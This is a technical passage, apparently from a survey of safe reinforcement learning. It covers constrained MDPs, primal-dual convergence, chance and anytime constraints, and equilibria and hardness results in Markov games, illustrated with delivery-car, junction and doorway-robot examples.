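The delivery car starts at $\lambda=0$ with $\eta=0.3$ and in every round chooses the policy that scores highest at the current $\lambda$. It chooses fast in the first five rounds, each of which raises $\lambda$ by 0.45, so $\lambda$ reaches 2.25. Slow now scores higher, and each slow round lowers $\lambda$ by 0.15. After two slow rounds $\lambda$ is 1.95 and fast scores higher again. From then on the car repeats a cycle of one fast round and three slow ones. Over each cycle the average cost is 0.5 and the average reward is 7, but every fast round costs four times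 the budget, and the car doesn't use the optimal policy in any round.

Practical algorithms change the policy more gradually. The natural policy gradient primal-dual method, which Ding and others introduced in 2020, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage for the penalised reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_{r-\lambda c}(s,a)\right)$$

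For finite problems with exactly known advantages, the 2022 paper proves that after $T$ rounds the average shortfall in reward is at most $7/\bigl((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T\bigr)$. The bound on the constraint violation also shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, even though the problem isn't convex. But with $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about five billion rounds to guarantee an average shortfall below 1, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 100. When the algorithm has to estimate the advantages from trial runs, the number of runs needed for error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

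The bound on the violation has the form

$$\left[\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(J_c(\pi_t)-d\bigr)\right]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The averaging comes first, so a very cautious round cancels a dangerous one. It is easy to see why a primal-dual method does well on this measure. Each round moves the price by $\eta$ times the overspend, so the total overspend, counting savings as negative, can't exceed the price divided by $\eta$. The delivery car's price never passes 2.4, so this total never passes 8. After 1,000 rounds the car has driven fast 254 times. Without cancellation, its total overspend is 381. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives a primal-dual algorithm for unknown constrained MDPs whose violation grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, and that bound allows cancellation as well.

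### Bounds without cancellation

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) apply $[\cdot]_+$ to each episode's constraint violation before summing over episodes. They tested the older method on a small random constrained MDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and it kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. Changing the learning rate affected how quickly the method oscillated but not the size of the oscillations.

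One remedy adds two terms to the Lagrangian, a bonus for random policies and a quadratic term in the Lagrange multiplier, both weighted by a number $\tau$. With the bonus, the delivery car's probability of driving fast changes smoothly instead of jumping when the multiplier crosses 2. The car can then settle on a policy, though one slightly off the correct one. With $\tau=0.1$, it drives fast about 35% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.7. With $\tau=0.01$, the cost falls to 0.52, but learning takes longer.

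With this method, Müller and colleagues proved that the total constraint violation over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but at that rate a tenfold reduction takes about $10^{14}$ times as many episodes. Their experiments did better than this bound, using settings chosen by hand instead of those from the theorem.

Later the same year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached a rate of $\sqrt K$ for both strong regret and violation, so reducing their per-episode averages tenfold takes only 100 times as many episodes. An earlier algorithm had the same rate but was slow because it solved linear programs over state-action frequencies. The 2024 method sets the penalty weight on violations to zero while an optimistic estimate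 puts the policy within the limits, and otherwise to $(L+1)/\rho$, where $L$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\rho$ is the margin by which the most cautious policy meets the limits. At the higher weight, no policy can gain by exceeding the limits. The algorithm takes $\rho$ as an input, so the engineer must know this margin beforehand.

These totals still allow some bad episodes, even at the end of training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* bounds the number of episodes needed for the last policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limits. For finite problems, it cuts this number from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is $10^6$ episodes instead of $10^{14}$. The paper also covers linear features, where the number of episodes depends on the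 features and not on the number of states.

Even a learner that has converged perfectly will send the delivery car out fast on a quarter of its runs. Its single policy has an expected cost of 0.5, which meets the budget, but a passenger on a fast run still faces a cost of 2. Better convergence cannot change this, because the constraint limits only the average cost across runs.

### The price of meeting a budget exactly

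A learner can only estimate costs, so theorists distinguish two aims. *Relaxed feasibility* lets the final policy exceed each budget by at most a small $\varepsilon$, while *strict feasibility* allows no excess. Both require the policy's reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The relaxed version is as easy as having no constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice for a learner that has to explore by its own actions, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. That matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. The strict version takes order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the slack, meaning the margin by which the most cautious policy meets the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already found the corresponding rate for learners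 with a simulator,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

and proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

Slack matters because a learner whose cost estimates may be off by $\Delta$ has to aim $\Delta$ below the budget to be sure of meeting it. The reward lost per unit of budget is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Lowering the delivery car's budget from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the best reward from 7 to 6.8, so the multiplier is 2. If the fast policy instead had a cost of 0.55 and the slow one 0.45, the slack at a budget of 0.5 would be only 0.05 and the multiplier would be 40, so lowering the budget by just 0.01 would lose 0.4 in reward. In general the multiplier can reach $1/\bigl((1-\gamma)\zeta\bigr)$. The cost estimates must be more accurate by that factor, which multiplies the number of samples needed by its square.

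For $\gamma=0.99$, the extra factor over the unconstrained rate is $(100/\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the slack. With a slack of 1, on a scale where the largest possible total cost is 100, the two million years of driving for the two-car junction become 20 billion. Adding limits can only increase this figure, because *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack as the smallest margin over all the limits, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. The sample requirement for long-run averages in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

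"Strict" is misleading here because the 2026 theorem concerns the expected cost of a mixture of all the policies from training, so individual policies and runs may still exceed the budget. What people most often demand of a vehicle is that it never collide. Meeting a budget of zero would ensure this, since a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in every run. But with a zero budget no policy can have any slack, so Slater's condition fails and the bounds above no longer apply.

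### Limits on runs and on moments

If an average is the wrong thing to limit, there are several alternatives. The delivery car makes it easy to compare them, assuming that every fast run costs exactly 2:

| Limit | Largest share of fast runs | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | 25% | 7 |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 0.5 | 5% | 6.2 |
| Worst 10% of runs cost at most 0.5 on average | 2.5% | 6.1 |
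| No run costs more than 0.5 | 0% | 6 |

The second row is a chance constraint, which limits how often bad runs happen, regardless of how bad they are. If a fast run had a cost of 20 instead of 2, the car could still drive fast 5% of the time. The third row is a tail-risk constraint, usually called *conditional value at risk*. At that cost, it would cut the share of fast runs to 0.25%.

Stricter types of limit tend to make policies harder to compute. The linear program works because expected costs add up over states and steps. The probability of exceeding a budget does not add up this way, because the right action depends on the cost the run has already accumulated. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that optimising a percentile of the total, or its mean minus its variance, is NP-hard in general.

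*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) studies *anytime constraints*, which require the running total of cost to stay within budget at every step of every run. Finding the best policy under these constraints is NP-hard even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot passes a row of parcels and can take or leave each one. Its reward is the value of the parcels it takes, its cost is their weight, and its budget is the load it can carry. Choosing the best parcels is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

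With two budgets, even finding an acceptable policy can be NP-hard. Suppose a robot chooses which of two batteries powers each of its jobs, and each battery holds exactly half the energy the jobs need in total. To stay within both budgets, the robot must split the jobs into two groups that need equal energy, which is the NP-hard partition problem.

Both puzzles are hard because their costs have many digits, so rounding helps. If the algorithm rounds costs to a coarse grid and adds the running total to the state, it can plan as in an ordinary MDP. With 100 levels of spending, there are 100 times as many states. McMahan gives polynomial-time algorithms whose policies earn at least the best reward and overspend by at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithms handle several constraints at once, including chance constraints, and extend to several decision-makers. For a single constraint, McMahan also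 finds near-optimal deterministic policies in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

A running total of cost covers only the past, but when a robot turns into a crowded corridor, the risk from that point on matters more than how carefully it drove before. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore limit the expected future cost after every history that can occur. In their example, a run starts in one of two equally likely states, and both lead to the same third state. A risky action there gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for runs from one starting state and 1 for runs from the other. A policy based only on the current state can never take the risky action, so it earns nothing. A policy that also uses the starting state can take it in the half of runs where the limit is 1.

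Gan and Mandal proved that finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, even if the policy may break the limits slightly, while finding one with memory takes only polynomial time. The policy with memory doesn't have to store the whole history, because the reward and the cost still to come are a sufficient summary.

State-wise constraints, which apply at each moment, seem the simplest. If the rules of motion are known, a planner can delete every forbidden action, then every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and so on backwards. Without the second step, the planner may react too late to prevent a violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement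 Guarantees*, distinguish states that are safe now from those that stay safe forever under a given policy.

One method trains a network to estimate a number that is zero exactly when no violation will ever follow. In its simplest form, the number is $\gamma^N$ for a violation $N$ steps ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash 25 steps ahead gives 0.78, but a crash 500 steps ahead gives 0.007, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a network's estimate. The method's theorem is that, with deterministic dynamics and exact gradients, each update can raise the reward and lower this number together. In an emergency-braking task, the learned policy stayed safe in every state tested, and its reward was on average 1.05% from the optimum. Control barrier functions, which engineers use in runtime safeguards, also address whether a system that is safe now can remain safe.

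### When the costs come from a wrong simulator

A *robust constrained MDP* combines budgets with the uncertainty sets of robust MDPs. The policy must stay within its budgets under the worst transition probabilities in the set. With this requirement, the zero duality gap no longer holds.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) derives the duality gap for a small example. Its formulas fit a machine that earns 1 for every step it works and must also rest. Each rest lasts one step, and each attempt to rest fails with an unknown probability. Suppose this probability is between 0 and 0.5, $\gamma=0.9$, and the discounted number of resting steps must be at least 2. The worst case for safety is that half the attempts fail, while the worst case for reward is that they all succeed, since resting earns nothing. The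 machine has to guard against both cases, even though they can't both be true. By these formulas, a policy that tries to rest with a fixed probability earns at most 6.67 in the worst case. The lowest upper bound from any Lagrange multiplier is 6.95. If the failure probability is known exactly, the gap disappears.

A machine with memory can do better, earning the full 6.95 by tossing a weighted coin once at the start and then either always trying to rest or never trying. Ganguly and Ghosh proved that policies based on the current state alone can be strictly worse than policies with memory in robust constrained MDPs, even with rectangular uncertainty sets. Policies based on the current state are enough in ordinary constrained MDPs and in robust MDPs without budgets.

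Their algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state. Whether a policy meets its limit can then depend on whether the worst-case probabilities are fixed or can change in response to what has happened so far. They give an example of a policy that just meets its limit when the probabilities are fixed but breaks it when they can change, and they choose the second, more cautious version. The algorithm needs order $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ simulator samples to violate the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Its reward is nearly as high as that of any policy that meets the limit along every possible trajectory. The problem does not require policies to be that cautious, so the true optimum may earn more.

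### Learning without breaking the limits

The guarantees so far let a learner exceed its safety limit while it learned, as long as it eventually stopped, but safe exploration forbids this. Zheng's lower bound shows that a learner can't explore safely without outside knowledge. Two environments can both match everything a robot has observed, even though an untried action is harmless in one and causes a crash in the other. No analysis of the data can tell the robot which environment it is in, so it must either never try the action or risk a crash.

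In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that their learner starts with a rough model of the machine, for instance from a simulator, and a number $B$ that limits how large and how irregular the model's error can be. The learner also needs at least one policy whose expected cost is below the budget, with a margin, under every behaviour of the machine that $B$ allows. The random disturbances must be Gaussian.

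Before each episode, the algorithm has $M$ randomly drawn models of the machine's dynamics, all consistent with the data so far. It looks for the most rewarding policy that meets a slightly tightened budget in every model. If that policy would yield too little information, the algorithm must choose one that visits less familiar states, still within the budget. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and faster policies become acceptable. The theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, and that the algorithm finishes with a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes.

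This works if at least one candidate is close to the real machine, and making sure of that can require many candidates. Vignola and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number, $M$. For a machine with six state variables and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 60 candidates when $B=1$, about 490,000 when $B=2$ and 1.6 trillion when $B=3$, even without the term for how close the candidate must be. They report that far fewer were enough in practice. For larger tasks, they replaced the statistical model behind the theorem with a set of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

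The guarantee depends mostly on $B$, which measures the sim-to-real gap. If $B$ is set too small, the guarantee doesn't hold. The data can't show whether $B$ is large enough, because they come only from places the robot has already been, and the error that matters may be elsewhere.

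## Theorems about several decision-makers

A robust MDP allows for error in the estimate of how often the other driver brakes, but it still treats that driver as part of the environment. A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, makes each driver a player with its own policy and reward. All players observe the state $s$ and act at the same time. If they choose the actions $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$, player $i$ receives $r_i(s,a)$ and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, so a game with one player is an MDP.

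The best policy for one driver now depends on what the others do, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, use the same inequality for two kinds of equilibrium:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}\le V_i^{\pi}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'$$

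Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' part of it, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which is zero for an exact equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium* the players randomise independently. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) they may coordinate through a shared random signal, and a player who deviates must decide to do so before seeing the signal.

### The junction as a game

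Suppose the two cars at the junction each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first car's payoff.

| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **First car waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two Nash equilibria are conventions in which one particular car always goes and the other always waits. In a third, each car chooses at random. If the other car goes with probability $p$, going has an average payoff of $-100p+(1-p)=1-101p$, and waiting has a payoff of 0. The two are equal at $p=1/101$, so when both cars go with that probability, neither can gain by changing. They crash in one meeting out of $101^2=10{,}201$ and both wait in 98% of meetings. The average payoff is 0, the same as never crossing.

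A traffic light that picks one of the two cars at random to go gives each an average payoff of 0.5, with no crashes. A car that ignored the light would average $-49.5$ if it always went and 0 if it always waited. Neither is better than obeying the light, so the light produces a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

But an equilibrium need not be safe. Suppose the light is faulty and shows green to both cars in one meeting out of 201, and otherwise to one car at random. Each car's average payoff is then $-100/201+100/201=0$. Always waiting would give a car no higher payoff, and always going would give it a far lower one, so obeying the light is still an equilibrium. It leads to about 50 times as many crashes as the random Nash equilibrium. Approximate equilibria allow even more crashes. If both cars go with probability 0.1, neither could gain more than 0.91 by changing its strategy, so this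 is an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon=1$, and the cars crash once in 100 meetings on average.

### Conventions that don't match

The easiest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct while the others' policies are frozen, but not while they are learning. At the junction, two learners that both start by going will crash, both switch to waiting, find the road clear, and both go again.

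Learners that do settle can still be incompatible with each other. Suppose one company trains its fleet by self-play and its cars learn to give way to traffic from the right, while another company's cars learn to give way to traffic from the left. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, and cars from the same fleet never crash into each other. When cars from different fleets meet, both give way if the first company's car has the other on its right, and neither does if it has the other on its left. If both arrangements are equally common, half of these meetings end in a crash.

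This can happen even when all players share one reward. A central planner can treat such a game as an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Garrido-Merchán points out that this conversion preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several equally good joint actions each separate learner will pick. The racing drones that Geles and colleagues trained had a similar problem when they faced pilots they hadn't trained with.

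### Zero-sum games

Mismatched conventions do no harm in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can calculate a policy with the best worst case. In a one-shot game this is a linear program, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the most one player can guarantee winning equals the least the other can guarantee losing. Any such policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any such policy for the other, so the players can train separately. With many states, the calculation resembles value iteration in an MDP, except that the computer solves a small zero-sum game in each state instead of picking the best action. Daskalakis and colleagues cite many algorithms that learn these equilibria efficiently.

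The result is a guarantee against any opponent, but at the junction the policy with the best worst case is to wait forever, because the worst case for a car that goes is a crash. Driving isn't zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a crash, and a car that treats it as zero-sum will rarely get across.

Opponents may also interfere with what a player knows. McMahan studies attackers who alter a player's observations, for instance by obscuring road signs, and opponents who share a false reward function to steer the other player's response. The best defence against manipulation is NP-hard to compute in general, though McMahan gives polynomial-time methods for attacks that do not alter the victim's view of the state.

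### Equilibria that depend only on the state

In a one-shot game with ordinary rewards, a CCE is easy to find because the inequality that defines it is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. A game with a fixed number of steps is also manageable if the rules are known. The computer solves the last step first, uses the resulting values as payoffs for the step before, and continues back to the start. The resulting policy is *nonstationary*, meaning that a car may act differently in the same position at step 40 and at step 41.

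RL usually produces stationary policies, which depend only on the state. An MDP always has an optimal stationary policy, and a discounted Markov game always has a stationary equilibrium, but the equilibrium can be hard to find. There is no last step to work backwards from, so the best action in each state depends on values that in turn depend on the actions chosen. In MDPs and zero-sum games, repeatedly recalculating the values shrinks their errors until they settle, but in games with general rewards they may not settle.

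Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, finding a stationary CCE that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ from every state is PPAD-hard, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. The theorem holds even with $\gamma=1/2$, where a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so the hardness doesn't depend on a long horizon.

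The proof uses games in which the players take turns. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to coordinate, and a CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The players' probabilities of choosing one of two actions can then represent the values on the wires of a circuit. Small groups of states, connected in loops, have rewards that force these probabilities to behave like arithmetic gates. An equilibrium therefore gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding such values is PPAD-hard. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves similar hardness for games where a single player's actions control how the state changes.

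These are worst-case results about games built from circuits, and a real junction may be much easier. They still rule out a general method. More simulation wouldn't help, because the problem is hard even when the rules of the game are fully known.

For nonstationary policies, Daskalakis and colleagues have good news even when the players must learn the rules. Their algorithm, SPoCMAR, works backwards from the last step. In each state, every player shifts probability towards the actions that have paid well there. States that the players have rarely visited count as having the highest possible reward, which encourages the players to explore them. The final policy is effectively a recording: for each state and step, it picks one of the joint actions from training at random, and all players have to pick the same one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is an $\varepsilon$-CCE, on average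 over the starting states, after order

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3A}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps and $A$ is the largest number of actions that any one player has. Earlier algorithms that returned policies of this kind needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the number of players. "Polynomial" is still generous for a formula like this. For the two-car junction, with 64 million states, 100 steps, 10 actions and $\varepsilon=1$, it gives about $2.6\times10^{44}$ episodes.

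*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) instead uses a central learner that controls both players during training. It searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium whose total reward is close to that of the best exact one. At the junction, this would exclude the random equilibrium. Some games without discounting have no exact stationary equilibrium, and for these the algorithm may return a proof that none exists. The algorithm must be given the set of possible transitions in advance, and exploration must be able to reach every relevant state and action with at least some minimum probability. The number of trial runs is polynomial, but that bound doesn't cover the computation needed to solve for the equilibrium.

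### Learning independently

Cars from different manufacturers won't train under a central learner. Results for one-shot games suggest they may not need one. A player's *regret* is the extra reward it would have earned by always using the best single policy in hindsight. In these games, if every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Simple algorithms achieve this without communication between players.

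Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this doesn't carry over to Markov games. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret to two players whose policies depend only on the current state, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. With three players, the result extends to policies with memory. If the players don't know the game, the number of episodes needed to guarantee low regret grows exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computation. These results hold even if one computer controls every player, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

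The reason is that independent players can coordinate only from one episode to the next, for example by following one convention in one episode and another in the next. Foster and colleagues build Markov games that repeat a one-shot game many times within an episode. A player with memory can work out from the early rounds which convention is in use and exploit it in the later ones. The players can then keep regret low only if they come close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

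V-learning, a popular algorithm, gets round this by having the players learn independently and only afterwards use shared random bits to extract a CCE from the history of their policies. Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that the policies played during the independent phase don't have low regret, assuming PPAD-hard problems can't be solved efficiently. Another drawback is that the policies in the extracted equilibrium depend on the history as well as the current state. Cars using this equilibrium would also have to share random numbers at the junction, through a traffic light or a radio link.

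Independent learning does work in *potential games*. These have a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its policy. The one-shot junction is an example. $\Phi$ is 0 if both cars wait, 1 if exactly one goes, and −99 if both go. When cars that go with probabilities $p$ and $q$ improve their own payoffs in small steps, they climb the same hill,

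$$\Phi(p,q)=p+q-101pq$$

The hill has two peaks, one for each convention, and a saddle at the random equilibrium. The cars will therefore almost always settle on a convention, but which one depends on where they start, so two fleets that train separately can end up with opposite conventions. The assumption is also strong for games with many states, though it holds whenever all players share the same reward.

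### Linear quadratic games

For one controller with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, policy gradient finds the best solution. Now let two drones carry one load, each with its own priorities:

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+G_1u^1_t+G_2u^2_t+\text{noise},\qquad \text{cost}_i=x_t^\top Q_ix_t+(u^i_t)^\top R_iu^i_t$$

Drone $i$ uses a linear controller $u^i=-K_ix$ and adjusts $K_i$ by policy gradient to lower its own cost. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) proved that both drones would stop adjusting only at a Nash equilibrium, but they may never stop. They also derived conditions under which policy gradient moves away from an equilibrium even when it starts very close by, and generated many games that meet these conditions. In simulations of such games, the controllers cycled, and even their average over time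 wasn't an equilibrium.

Every small step by a single controller lowers the same cost, but with two controllers, a step that lowers one drone's cost may raise the other's, so there may be no quantity that falls at every step. The random equilibrium at the junction is unstable in a similar way. If one car goes slightly less often than once in 101 meetings, the other gains by going more, which makes the first go even less. The cars eventually reach a convention, but the drones in the linear quadratic games have no other equilibrium to reach.

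Convergence is easier to guarantee in the zero-sum version, where the first player tries to lower a single cost and the second tries to raise it. Zhang, Yang and Başar proved in 2019 that policy gradient converges to the equilibrium if the second player finds its best response after every step by the first. The first player then descends a single function, its worst-case cost. Robust control has this form, with a disturbance such as wind as the second player. For players with separate costs, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) proved that policy gradient also converges in games with a finite number of steps if the system has enough random noise.

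### Limits that several agents share

Equilibria can include crashes, so safety constraints have to be added separately. Most methods take these constraints from constrained MDPs and therefore don't assure safety at every moment, as Li and Azizan (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*. They also use the primal-dual method, which relies on a zero duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for one agent, but it can be positive when there are several.

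Suppose two warehouse robots meet at a doorway that is wide enough for one. If exactly one goes, it gets through and the team earns 1. If both go or both wait, neither gets through and the team earns 0. Each robot must get through in at least 16% of meetings. With a shared coin toss, they can take turns and always earn 1. Without it, they decide independently, going with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and get through with probabilities $p(1-q)$ and $q(1-p)$. The team does best with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.4$. One robot then gets through in 36% of meetings and the other in 16%, so the team earns 0.52 on average.

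The Lagrangian gives a bound of 1 in both cases, because once the multipliers are fixed, the team does best by always sending the same robot, which requires no coin. Without a coin, this leaves a duality gap of 0.48 that no choice of multipliers can close. A primal-dual learner tends to switch between always sending one robot and always sending the other, and each policy breaks a limit.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is a general problem. When agents randomise independently, the average of two policies' state-action frequencies isn't always achievable by a third policy. Independence adds quadratic equations to the linear program, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem. The duality gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires coordination,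 and it is 3/4 in their example. Their bound on the primal-dual method's constraint violation therefore doesn't shrink to zero. With one constraint, it allows a violation of up to half the slack, however long training lasts.

A shared source of randomness closes the duality gap, because any average of joint policies is then also a joint policy. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) states that strong duality holds for cooperative teams whose set of policies is convex. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the doorway robots' set of policies isn't convex in the relevant sense. Averaging "always send the first" and "always send the second" requires a shared coin flip, which the robots don't have.

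Another repair, proposed by Chen and colleagues, avoids the dual problem by working directly on the constrained problem. The algorithm's error includes a term that vanishes only if the Q-function splits up among the agents in a particular way. They give one example where the algorithm reaches the optimum while the primal-dual method always breaks the limits, and another where the reverse happens.

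*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for potential games with constraints. Each agent solves a constrained MDP while the others' policies stay fixed, and the agents then adopt the change that brings the largest improvement. This converges to a Nash policy in finite games with a fixed number of steps, and a version for unknown games also explores safely. The method avoids the dual problem. The paper's 2023 version describes a game in which solving the dual might not return a Nash policy that satisfies the constraints, even though there is no duality gap. A Nash policy can still perform poorly. If both doorway robots go half the time, the team earns 0.5 and neither robot can raise this alone, so the method could stop there.

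The agents in that method have to coordinate their updates. *Independent Learning In Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes this requirement. Each agent sees only the shared state and its own actions and rewards, and takes small policy gradient steps towards an approximate constrained equilibrium. The proof shows that every policy along the way stays within the shared limit, assuming there is some slack in that limit.

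Even a shared state is hard to provide in a large network. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents use information from a limited neighbourhood and give each agent its own safety constraint. They assume that the multipliers stay bounded, and prove convergence only to an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help. This point may be neither optimal nor a Nash equilibrium. The error from ignoring distant agents is of order $\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$, where $\kappa$ is the distance at which the algorithm cuts off information and $\kappa_p$ is the distance over which each policy depends on other agents, both measured in network links. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa_p=1$, reducing this factor to 1% requires a cut-off of about 460 links, which would include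 every agent in most networks.

### What the hardness results assume

A hardness result usually shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for others that people believe to be hard. One such belief fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm needs time that grows as $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that takes only

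$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The results on equilibria rest on other assumptions:

| What is hard | Players | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary CCE, good from every state | 2 | PPAD ≠ P | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Stationary CCE from given starting states, error shrinking as $1/S$ | 2 | PPAD ≠ P | Same |
| The same with a constant error | 2 | PPAD ≠ P and "PCP for PPAD" | Same |
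| Low regret with policies based on the state | 2 | PPAD ≠ P | Foster and colleagues |
| Low regret with any policies | 3 | No fast randomised algorithm for PPAD | Same |
| Low regret in an unknown game | Many | None | Same |

PPAD ≠ P means that the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm. Refuting ETH wouldn't affect this assumption, since a slightly faster exponential algorithm for 3-SAT wouldn't give a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD. The main evidence for the assumption comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists constructions of hard PPAD problems from several sources, including noisy linear equations, repeated squaring and the Diffie–Hellman problem, so the evidence doesn't depend on any single one.

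"PCP for PPAD" is the statement that a circuit problem like the one used in Daskalakis and colleagues' proof stays hard even if a solver is allowed to get a small fraction of the gates wrong. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a precise version. The statement was a conjecture when Daskalakis and colleagues relied on it. OpenAI has since announced a proof, which would leave PPAD ≠ P as the only assumption in the third row. Some papers, such as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), still list PCP for PPAD as a hypothesis.

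PPAD-ETH, a close relative of ETH, does appear in work on exactly how slow equilibrium algorithms must be. It is the assumption that the central problem of PPAD takes roughly exponential time. Under this assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that finding even very rough Nash equilibria in one-shot games takes about $N^{\log N}$ time for some fixed number of players, where $N$ is the size of the payoff table. For $N=1{,}000$, that is around $10^{30}$ steps. They note that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because "roughly exponential" already allows for savings of the size that refuted ETH.

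Most bounds that did assume ETH need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The practical effect is even smaller. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

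## Experiments on simulated benchmarks

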